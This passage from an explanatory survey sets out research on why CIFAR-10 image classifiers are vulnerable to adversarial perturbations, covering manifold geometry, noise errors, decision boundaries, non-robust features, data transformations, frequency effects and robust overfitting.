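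$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{n-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac n2+1\right)}\left(\frac{\sqrt k}{2}\right)^{k}$$

of the region that has to be correct, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. With $n=3{,}072$ and $k=26$, the highest estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, this is less than $10^{-24}$.

Adversarially trained networks classify most attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, even though a typical test image is about 15 times the perturbation budget away from the nearest training image, far outside every ball. A network can therefore classify images correctly outside the balls, although the calculation shows that checking the balls guarantees almost nothing there.

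Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained ordinary networks to tell apart two concentric circles and then added dimensions in which the data did not vary. The networks became steadily less robust as dimensions were added. With no added dimensions, 88% of the attacks pointed within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, and with 499 added dimensions, 93% did. The 88% figure is better evidence that attacks tend to be perpendicular, because only 11% of random directions in a plane would be that close to perpendicular, while practically all would be with 499 added dimensions.

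Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset of letters by applying random shifts, rotations and similar transformations to 1,000 fonts. Because they knew how each image was generated, they could search for the valid letter image closest to any attacked image. It was almost always the original, so the attack had left the manifold, the surface formed by valid letter images, at nearly a right angle. They got a similar result on handwritten characters with an approximate manifold. Random noise would also leave a thin surface at nearly a right angle, so although the test confirms that attacked images are not valid letters, it doesn't show that leaving the manifold is what fools the network.

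Stutz and colleagues then restricted the attacker to images on the manifold. Adversarial examples still existed there, but they were much harder to find and involved meaningful changes, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. Training on them improved standard accuracy, which suggests that they are ordinary test errors found by deliberate search. The off-manifold account therefore explains most attacks but not all.

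None of these experiments used CIFAR-10. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) pointed out that earlier work on the idea had relied on synthetic data and small datasets. The closest evidence for CIFAR-10 is Fawzi's finding that an ordinary WideResNet is much harder to fool when the attacker is limited to images a generator can produce.

### Errors in random noise

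Random noise also takes an image off the manifold, and it fools networks far less often than attacks do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that the two kinds of error nevertheless have the same source. Imagine a flat decision boundary at an ℓ2 distance $d$ from an image, and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part also has standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the input dimension. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, then

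$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ again converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations.

With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. The noise has a typical length of $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx5.54$, about 24 times that distance. In three dimensions, its typical length would be only 0.17. A network can therefore classify 99% of the noisy images correctly and still have an error much closer to the original image.

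Ford and colleagues tested the formula on three CIFAR-10 networks: one with ordinary training, one trained on noisy images, and Mądry's. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of its noisy copies, and they used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts. Mądry's network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted. An ordinary network therefore has nearby errors for the same reason that it makes occasional mistakes in heavy noise, and they don't require a strangely shaped boundary.

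If a flat decision boundary lies farther from an image than the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the network will misclassify at most about 3 in 10 million noisy copies of that image at a noise level of 0.1. Trained networks make far more errors than this. Ford and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15, and it classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

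A network can also become robust to small attacks without making fewer errors in noise, as Mądry's MNIST network did. Adversarial training can even make other kinds of error more common. When the contrast of the pictures was severely altered, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, measured how often random changes to an image fool a classifier that a deliberate attack can fool. They trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In a typical pair, the network classified 95.8% of test images correctly, and an attack succeeded on 90.0% of images. For every image with a successful attack, they tried 2,000 random changes at several sizes. The table gives the share of these images on which at least one of the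 2,000 changes fooled the network.

| Maximum length of the random changes | Images misclassified at least once |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.17% |
| 5 times the attack | 2.57% |
| 10 times the attack | 40.57% |

For a flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$ and random changes of length up to $\delta$, they proved that each try succeeds with a probability of at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

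On CIFAR-10, with $\delta=10\varepsilon$, a random change has about a one in ten million chance of crossing a flat boundary, so 2,000 tries should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. They succeeded on 40.57%. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction for each image and so overestimated the distance to the nearest error. If the true distance were half the estimate, about 0.3% of random changes would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 tries would almost always find an error. A boundary that bends towards the image in many directions would also raise the success rate.

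Testing with moderate random noise misses nearly all the weaknesses an attacker can find. Training on noise is also of limited use. Sutton and colleagues found that it barely reduced vulnerability but considerably lowered accuracy, while Ford and colleagues measured a moderate gain in robustness, smaller than that from adversarial training.

### The March 2026 study of dimension

The work on noise looks at the surroundings of individual photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead considered every possible input that a network confidently assigns to a class. For class $c$, this is the set

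$$\{x\in[0,1]^{3072} : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the class. They call it the network's perceptual manifold. Their hypothesis is that this set spreads through almost the whole input space. Every photograph of a dog would then have something nearby that the network confidently labels "cat".

To draw a sample from the set, they start with an image whose colour values are random numbers between 0 and 1. They adjust the image along the gradient to raise the probability of the chosen class, clip any value outside the range to 0 or 1, and repeat until the probability exceeds 0.9. They collected a million samples for a class this way.

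They then measured how many directions the samples vary in. Let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{3072}$ be the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are perpendicular to one another. The participation ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the ratio drops to 324/90 = 3.6, because one direction accounts for half of the total variance.

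A second measure estimates the dimension from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, much as Pope and colleagues did with photographs. The ordinary network in the table is the undefended WideResNet-28-10 from RobustBench.

| Measure | Photographs of one class | Ordinary WideResNet | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 250 |
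| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 20 to 24 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

The nearest-neighbour figures for the networks are lower bounds. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension, and the estimates were still rising at a million samples. Salvatore and colleagues expect the ranking of the networks to stay the same with more samples.

They used a toy model to connect dimension with vulnerability. Suppose the set is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, centred at a random point in a cube with $D$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from another random point $x$ to the ellipsoid $\mathcal E$ is then about

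$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. The second term applies only if the point also lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. With $D=3{,}072$, Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance at about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension and about 50 for one that has all 3,072 dimensions.

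The model's distances are much larger than those attackers work with. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7.1, whereas the longest change that the 8/255 budget permits is 1.74. The model also gives similar distances for the most robust networks and real photographs. A set with 250 dimensions would lie about 21.7 from a random point and a set with 10 dimensions about 22.6, provided both are wide enough for the second term to vanish. If distance in this model determined robustness, a network with 250 dimensions would be almost as robust as one with 10.

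### How well the dimension hypothesis holds up

Both of the hypothesis's predictions held across 18 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had lower participation ratios, although nobody had trained them for that. Networks with lower ratios also produced samples farther from the starting noise, with a squared distance of about 600 for the lowest ratios and close to zero for the highest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances and ranked the networks in nearly the same order. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs, and more robust networks again had lower ratios.

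The relationship is fairly loose at the lower end. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Its robust accuracy was more than half that of the best networks, but its frog samples spread almost as widely as those of a network with no robustness.

A larger problem is that the samples begin as noise. A million unadjusted noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, nearly the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. A tiny change to the noise is enough for that network to confidently label it a cat, so its "cat" samples are still almost the same noise images. A robust network requires a large change, which gives the samples a common structure. The participation ratio therefore depends on how much the noise has to change, which is itself a kind of robustness, so it would correlate somewhat with robust accuracy even if dimension had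 no effect on robustness.

An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions, fits this reading. Salvatore and colleagues sampled one set of images that CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" and another that it matched closely to a string of random letters. Both sets had practically the same ratio, above 135,000. Since the random letters describe nothing, the ratio can't reflect what CLIP has learned about a concept.

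The participation ratio also measures spread more than dimension. A few isolated points on each of the 3,072 axes would have a very high ratio but fill no volume. In the strict sense, the set of confident inputs has 3,072 dimensions for all these networks. A network's probabilities change continuously with the image, so if an input scores above 0.9, all sufficiently close inputs do too. Robust networks can differ in the size and shape of this set but not in its dimension.

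The 90% threshold also excludes most real photographs from a robust network's confident set, because robust networks typically give the right answer a probability of only 60% to 70% on test images. Nor does an attacker need to reach 90% confidence, since an attack succeeds whenever a wrong class has the highest probability. This is probably why attacks of length at most 1.74 still succeed on a fifth of the images that Bartoldson's network classifies correctly, although robust networks' confident sets seem to be more than ten times as far away.

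For nearly all networks and classes, the samples look like noise. But a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its ratios were lowest (140, 133 and 80). Since these images also began as noise, the network's gradients must contain a fair amount of information about what the animals look like. To show that dimension causes vulnerability, someone would have to train networks specifically to shrink these sets and test whether the networks became more robust. Salvatore and colleagues suggest this but have not done it.

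### Decision boundaries in up to fifty directions

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (November 2026), Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and looked for the shortest change that would move each image across a decision boundary. They then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on up to fifty changes. They did this for two versions each of a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

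The table shows accuracy when an attacker is limited to either the first or the tenth of these directions. Standard accuracy is 95.25% for the ordinary network and 90.83% for the adversarially trained one.

| ℓ2 length of the change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% |
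| 0.25 | 1.91% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 90.83% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.33% | 73.57% |

Within the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, every image had at least ten mutually perpendicular perturbations that fooled the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network had ten such perturbations for only about 4% of the images it classified correctly.

Random combinations of these directions also reached a boundary at similar distances, and the distance grew slowly and smoothly as the team added directions. Around an ordinary network's images, then, the errors form large connected regions. This contradicts an early suggestion by Szegedy's team that adversarial examples occupy tiny isolated pockets, and a later proposal that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary. Fifty directions are fewer than 2% of the 3,072, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim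 that a class spreads through nearly all of them.

The boundaries around an image cannot all be flat. If the nearest boundary were flat, no change perpendicular to the shortest path to it could cross it. Nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, would therefore allow at most nine perpendicular directions found by taking the shortest path each time, but attacks have found more. Paiton and colleagues confirmed the bending by measuring curvature, and found that boundaries near attacked images curve more than those between pairs of test images. Ford's formula can still hold approximately, because it involves only the distance to the nearest error and the error rate in noise.

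Adversarial training moved the decision boundaries farther away and made them flatter, especially close to the images. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or standard accuracy. After adversarial training, the wrong labels near an image were also more varied for every class except bird and ship. Paiton and colleagues concluded that these labels reflect similarity between classes less closely than they do without it.

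### Features that share neurons

Other researchers look for the cause inside the network. In this work, a feature is a pattern the network detects, such as fur or a wheel. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the layer's activations. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere with one another.

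Suppose two neurons represent five features whose directions are 72° apart, like the points of a regular pentagon. When the next layer reads one feature, it also picks up 0.31 of each neighbouring feature and −0.81 of each of the other two. An attacker who can change the strength of every feature by 0.1 can then shift the reading by

$$0.1\times(1+0.31+0.31+0.81+0.81)\approx0.32,$$

more than three times as much as without interference. This is Goodfellow's argument about adding up many small changes, applied to features instead of pixels.

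Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that changing the amount of superposition in small artificial networks changed their robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They tested only the effect of adversarial training in a ResNet-18, where it also reduced superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted attacks on artificial networks from the arrangement of the features and found similar behaviour in a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10.

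For real image classifiers, this evidence is mostly correlational. Adversarial training might reduce superposition as a side effect while making the network robust in some other way. Superposition can't be necessary for adversarial examples, because Goodfellow's linear classifier had no hidden neurons for features to share and was still easy to fool. In language models, Nick Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of one model's neurons have a single main function, and Anthropic researchers found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

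### Cats and automobiles

Robustness varies widely between classes, which an average over the whole test set hides. Cat, bird, deer and dog are usually the least robust. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 with PGD and compared classes, using perturbations of up to 8/255 for the attack. The model's standard accuracy on automobiles was 93% and its robust accuracy was 67%. On cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. An attacker could therefore turn 28% of the correctly classified automobiles and 74% of the correctly classified cats into errors.

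Dogs and deer are among the least robust classes, yet they produced the most recognisable samples and some of the lowest participation ratios in the dimension study. These results are compatible because a small "dog" region makes it hard to turn other pictures into dogs. How easily an attacker can turn a dog into something else depends on the regions of the other nine classes.

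## Experiments that alter the training images

Measurements of trained networks rarely show which properties cause their vulnerability and which are side effects. Several teams have therefore changed the training images, trained new networks on them, and compared the results. If robust accuracy changes while the training method stays the same, something in the images contributes to the change.

### Patterns that predict the label and break under attack

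Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these patterns as readily as they use tails or ears. An attacker can then reverse the patterns without changing anything a person would notice.

Their definitions, which build on a toy model by Tsipras and colleagues, cover a task with two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho>0$

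$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho .$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0 .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose each image consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. An attacker may change each number by 0.2.

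| Numbers the classifier uses | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| Second only | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Both, weighted for the best standard accuracy | 98.7% | 7.6% |

The most accurate classifier weights each number by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1 and 40, so the classifier relies mostly on the second number, which the attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues proved that for classes of this kind, adversarial training has the same effect as overestimating how much each number varies. This lowers the weight on numbers like the second.

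The second number also hardly varies across the data, like the direction in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries. But here that direction carries information about the label, so tilting the boundary towards it makes the classifier more accurate on new images.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Nobody can list the features of a real photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to find them. Their first experiment on CIFAR-10 had four steps:

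1. Train a ResNet-50 with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. Take a training image $x$ and record the activations $g(x)$ in the network's last layer before the output.
3. Start from another training image, chosen at random, and adjust it over 1,000 gradient steps to bring its activations close to $g(x)$.
4. Give the result the label of $x$. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

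The random starting image brings in other patterns, but they are unrelated to the label, so they can't help the new network. As a control, the team also rebuilt the images from the features of an ordinary network. They tested every network on the original test images, using PGD.

| Training images | Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
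| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was not trained on any attacked images, but it still had 21.85% robust accuracy at the standard ℓ2 budget. When the rebuilding started from random noise instead of a photograph, this rose to 29.40%. Changing only the training images can therefore raise robust accuracy by 20 to 30 points, though the result is still far below the 70.90% of the robust network that supplied the features. At the smaller budget, a network trained on the rebuilt images had a robust accuracy of 77.33% on those images, 62.49% on test images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.27% on real test images. About half of the drop comes from overfitting,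 and the rest from the difference between rebuilt and real photographs.

The effect is smaller under other tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built similar datasets and measured at most 18.93% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same ℓ2 budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, half the usual one, they measured 12.37% in one test and 3.52% in another. They concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability.

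The robustness gained from the rebuilt images also comes from adversarial training, because an adversarially trained network selected their features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that this resembles distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. New networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights. But the experiment does not show how to find robust features without first training a robust network.

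### Labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary photographs:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to find a change of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network assign the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class, and train a new network on the resulting dataset.

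In one version, the target class is random, so a picture labelled "cat" may show anything. In the other, the target is always the next class in the list, so every picture labelled "cat" shows a bird. The changes are nearly invisible, so the labels look wrong to a person. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

| Network used to make the changes | Random target | Next class as target |
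|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% |

The 43.7% is the more striking result, because a network that learned what these training pictures visibly show would call birds cats and get almost every test image wrong. The new network gave these shifted labels to only 16.2% of the test images. When the changes came from the robust network, the new network did learn the visible content, giving the shifted label to 65.5% of the test images and the correct one to 5.8%.

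The nearly invisible changes made to fool an ordinary network must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. These patterns also occur outside the original test set, since the new networks scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later.

This also helps explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. Attacks against the original ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images, as we would expect if the networks pick up the same faint patterns.

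### Objections and replies

In a 2019 discussion of these experiments in the online journal Distill, Preetum Nakkiran described adversarial perturbations he had designed not to transfer to other networks. A network trained on images with these perturbations, labelled with the target class, did not learn to classify ordinary photographs. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit no useful feature. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that they had shown one source of vulnerability without excluding others, and that networks will remain vulnerable as long as training lets them use non-robust features.

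*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) builds on this distinction, calling the second kind "adversarial bugs" and describing them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. If such bugs are common, removing every non-robust feature from the training images would still leave a network open to attack. This may be one reason the rebuilt images gave only modest robustness.

The first of Gabriel Goh's two further objections is that a small change can slightly strengthen robust features of the target class, and a network could learn from this leakage. He found that leakage could account for a small amount of the accuracy when the targets were random. The 25.2% in the table, from changes made with a robust network, also suggests some leakage. Leakage is a much weaker objection to the 43.7%, because the robust features in that version point strongly to the wrong class.

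Goh also objected that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature includes features whose fragile part contains no information. For example, the sum of a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile pattern that predicts nothing is useful, but an attacker can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that their definitions allow this, but answered that if attacks changed only such uninformative patterns, networks trained on the relabelled images could not have classified real photographs.

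A third possibility is that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns entangled with robust features from dataset artefacts independent of them. It argues that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than adversarial perturbations suggest.

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside classification. They trained networks on images rebuilt from robust and from ordinary networks, using three tasks that need no labels: matching altered copies of the same picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned. Networks trained on the images with robust features kept at least 79.1% of the accuracy achieved with the original CIFAR-10 images on every task, including ordinary classification. Networks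 trained on the images with non-robust features kept only 30.7% on the worst task. Attacks transferred well between architectures trained for classification but poorly between networks trained on different tasks. Li and colleagues therefore described non-robust features as shortcuts that work for only one kind of training.

How the images were built may explain part of this difference. An image rebuilt from an ordinary network's features still looks mostly like the random photograph it started from. That photograph is unrelated to the assigned label, but training without labels is likely to capture it and miss the faint pattern. In any case, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures classification, and even a shortcut can make a classifier vulnerable.

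Changing the training task does not by itself make networks robust. Salvatore and colleagues note that attacks also fool CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with text. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 ImageNet models with visible changes such as geometric masks and corruptions. The average share of images on which these changes fooled a model was 34.3% for models trained with labels, 28.4% for self-supervised models and 27.9% for contrastive ones. The attacks used no gradients and had no size limit, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against perturbations limited to 8/255.

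### Saturated photographs and smoothed digits

The rebuilt and relabelled images depend on a trained network to choose what to change. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, used fixed formulas instead. Their saturation formula pushes each CIFAR-10 colour value $x$ towards 0 or 1:

$$\hat x=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12 .$$

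At saturation level $p=2$, the image stays the same. At $p=8$, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and as $p$ grows, every value approaches 0 or 1. People can still recognise the objects. For each level, the team trained one WideResNet-28-4 with standard training and another with adversarial training, then tested both on images saturated to the same level. The attack was PGD at 8/255.

| Saturation level | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
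|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (less contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| No limit | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 16, the ordinary network's standard accuracy fell by only 2 points, while the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy rose by 36 points.

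Saturation moves colour values away from one half, which explains much of this. The two values closest to one half are 127/255 and 128/255. Saturation at level 8 moves them to 0.375 and 0.625, so an attacker who can change a value by at most 0.031 cannot push it across one half. A classifier can therefore undo every permitted attack by rounding each value to 0 or 1. It then has to classify fully saturated images, which an ordinary network does with 80.3% accuracy, and robust accuracies from level 8 upwards are close to that figure. At level 4 the same two values are 0.469 and 0.531, almost exactly as far from one half as the attacker can move them, and robust accuracy is only 64.0%.

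The ordinary network's 92.9% accuracy at level 16 comes partly from small differences that rounding would erase. An attacker can overwrite many of these differences, so they act as non-robust features. The adversarially trained network mostly doesn't use them, and its standard accuracy is 13 points lower.

Ding and colleagues did the reverse with the MNIST digits, which are already nearly black and white, by smoothing their edges. Ordinary networks still classified about 99% of the digits correctly. With adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 95.1% on the original digits to 83.1% on the smoothest ones. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised it to 98.1%.

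The distribution of pixel values is therefore one cause of low robust accuracy when the perturbation to each value has a fixed limit. It explains only part of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10, because even the smoothest digits had almost twice the robust accuracy of the original photographs, with a limit nearly ten times as large.

A dataset can also be harder to classify but easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, an ordinary network reached 92.7% standard accuracy, and an adversarially trained one reached 65.3% robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues reduced the pictures to outlines, standard accuracy fell to 88.3% and robust accuracy rose to 86.6%.

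They tested two other explanations. Saturated values lie near the ends of the permitted scale, which leaves the attacker less room, but letting the attack go beyond 0 and 1 changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.3 points. Saturation also moves the classes farther apart. The team rescaled three versions of MNIST to have the same average distance between classes, but robust accuracy still ranged from 89.6% to 98.5% across the three.

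Even brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 photographs changed robust accuracy considerably, but it barely affected ordinary networks' standard accuracy. Robust accuracy at 8/255 therefore depends partly on how the pictures were exposed and processed.

### Fine detail and broad shapes

Other researchers have altered how much detail the images contain. A Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad shapes and shading, while high frequencies form edges and fine texture. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into these two parts in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. For some test images, the low-frequency part looked almost the same as the original to a person, but a ResNet-18 misclassified it. The network correctly classified the high-frequency part, which people could barely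 make out.

To see how much each frequency range contributes beyond these selected examples, Wang and colleagues trained networks on one range alone and tested them on complete images. A network trained on only the lowest 5% or so of the frequencies reached 61.67% accuracy. One trained on all the other frequencies reached 20.02%, and training on only the higher of those gave results little better than guessing. The test puts networks trained on fine detail at a disadvantage, because complete images contain broad shapes that were absent from their training images.

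Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, removed frequencies at random during training and left the test images complete. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies lowered accuracy by only about 2% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 35% on ImageNet. Networks can evidently classify CIFAR-10 fairly well with little of the broad structure that people rely on.

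Blurring the images does not solve the problem, because adversarial perturbations are not limited to fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images and found that an ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. PGD perturbations against this network were spread evenly over the frequencies, and looked like fine noise only in comparison with photographs, which are mostly low-frequency. A filter that keeps the lowest 15 × 15 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in each colour channel still leaves an attacker 675 independent directions in which to change the image. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise reports that training on blurred CIFAR-10 images made networks less sensitive to high-frequency noise, but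 notes that this would not help against attacks that use a broader range of frequencies.

Wang and colleagues noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters, which makes the networks respond less to fine detail. They tried a related shortcut, smoothing an ordinary network's filters directly. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

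| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, with strongly smoothed filters | 63.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% |

Smoothing lowered standard accuracy more than adversarial training did, and its robust accuracy was about a fifth as high. Smooth filters are mostly a by-product of robustness, and copying them adds little robustness.

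Adversarial training also changes which frequencies a network is most vulnerable to. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations against an adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much like the content of photographs. Maiya and colleagues limited attacks to one frequency at a time and found that high-frequency attacks worked best on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, while low-frequency attacks worked best on adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, the lower frequencies mattered most for both kinds of network, so the weakness to high frequencies is partly a property of CIFAR-10.

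What a network learns to withstand depends on more than frequency. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency wave patterns, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. Fog and the noise differ in how their waves line up to form a picture, which the average mix of frequencies does not capture.

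## Experiments with more training data

An adversarially trained network can withstand attacks on nearly all of its 50,000 training images and still misclassify about half of the test images when they are attacked. That many training images may be enough to learn an accurate classifier but too few to learn a robust one. Researchers have tested this by adding training images, first from the web and then from image generators.

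### Robust on the training images only

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) trained a WideResNet against PGD on CIFAR-10. The network classified the attacked training images almost perfectly, but its robust accuracy on the test images was only 47%. The robust generalisation gap, which is the difference between robust accuracy on the training and test images, was therefore about 50 points. Without the attack, accuracy on the test images was about 87%. On MNIST, the same method gave about 90% robust accuracy and a small gap.

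Longer training makes the problem worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy throughout. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes over the training set. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the loss on attacked training images was still going down. They named this decline robust overfitting, and found drops of 6.6 points on SVHN and 6.7 on CIFAR-100. Such declines are rare in ordinary training, so practitioners usually train for as long as they can.

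Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. A ResNet-18 kept a robust accuracy of 53.1%, close to its peak of 53.3%, when 1,000 training images were held out to choose the stopping point. Penalizing large weights, blanking out patches of images and blending pairs of images all did worse, with robust accuracies between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training.

Early stopping probably also accounts for much of the apparent progress from Mądry's network to TRADES. The published TRADES result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy under PGD fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped early, did slightly better than the published TRADES result against the same attack.

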